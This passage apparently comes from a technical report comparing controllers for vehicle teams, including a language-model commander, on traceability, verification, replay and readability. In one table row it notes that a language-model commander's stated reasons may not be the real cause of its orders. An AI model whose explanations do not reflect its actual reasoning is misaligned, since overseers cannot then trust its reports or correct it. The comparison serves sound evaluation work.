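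### The controllers side by side

None of these controllers can correct a false input without another source of information. If the software places an opponent half a metre from vehicle 3 when nobody is there, R3 will trigger an attack, and the trace of that decision will be complete and correct. The rule-based teams may also have had an easier task in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They report perception scores only for the teams that used vision-language models, which suggests that the other teams received exact positions from the simulator. In the field, a rule-based team would need its own perception software, which might well be a neural network.

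The table assumes that each controller's log is complete. Its verification entries describe what software or a mathematician can establish, since people find it hard to work out everything a set of formal rules allows.

| Controller | Accuracy of inputs | Causal trace | Verification | Replay | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Depends on the sensors and perception software | Complete, if the log includes the terms of each score | Each action, and sometimes all possible cases | Exact | Good with 11 rules, poor with 6,000 |
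| Reactive | Depends on each unit's own sensors | Complete for each unit, with no plan for the group | Easy for one unit, rarely possible for a group | Exact for one unit; a group also needs every position and the timing | Very good for one unit, poor for a group |
| Behaviour tree | Same as for rules | Complete, including why earlier branches failed | Each branch, and sometimes the whole tree | Exact if no node is random | Good until the tree gets large |
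| Learned policy | Same as for rules | No named reasons, only the effects of changed inputs | Mostly tests of its actions | Exact with the stored weights and random seed | Poor |
| Language-model commander | The written report can add errors of its own | Uncertain, because the stated reasons may not be the cause | Each order, against rules that someone has written | The same report can lead to different orders | Very good |
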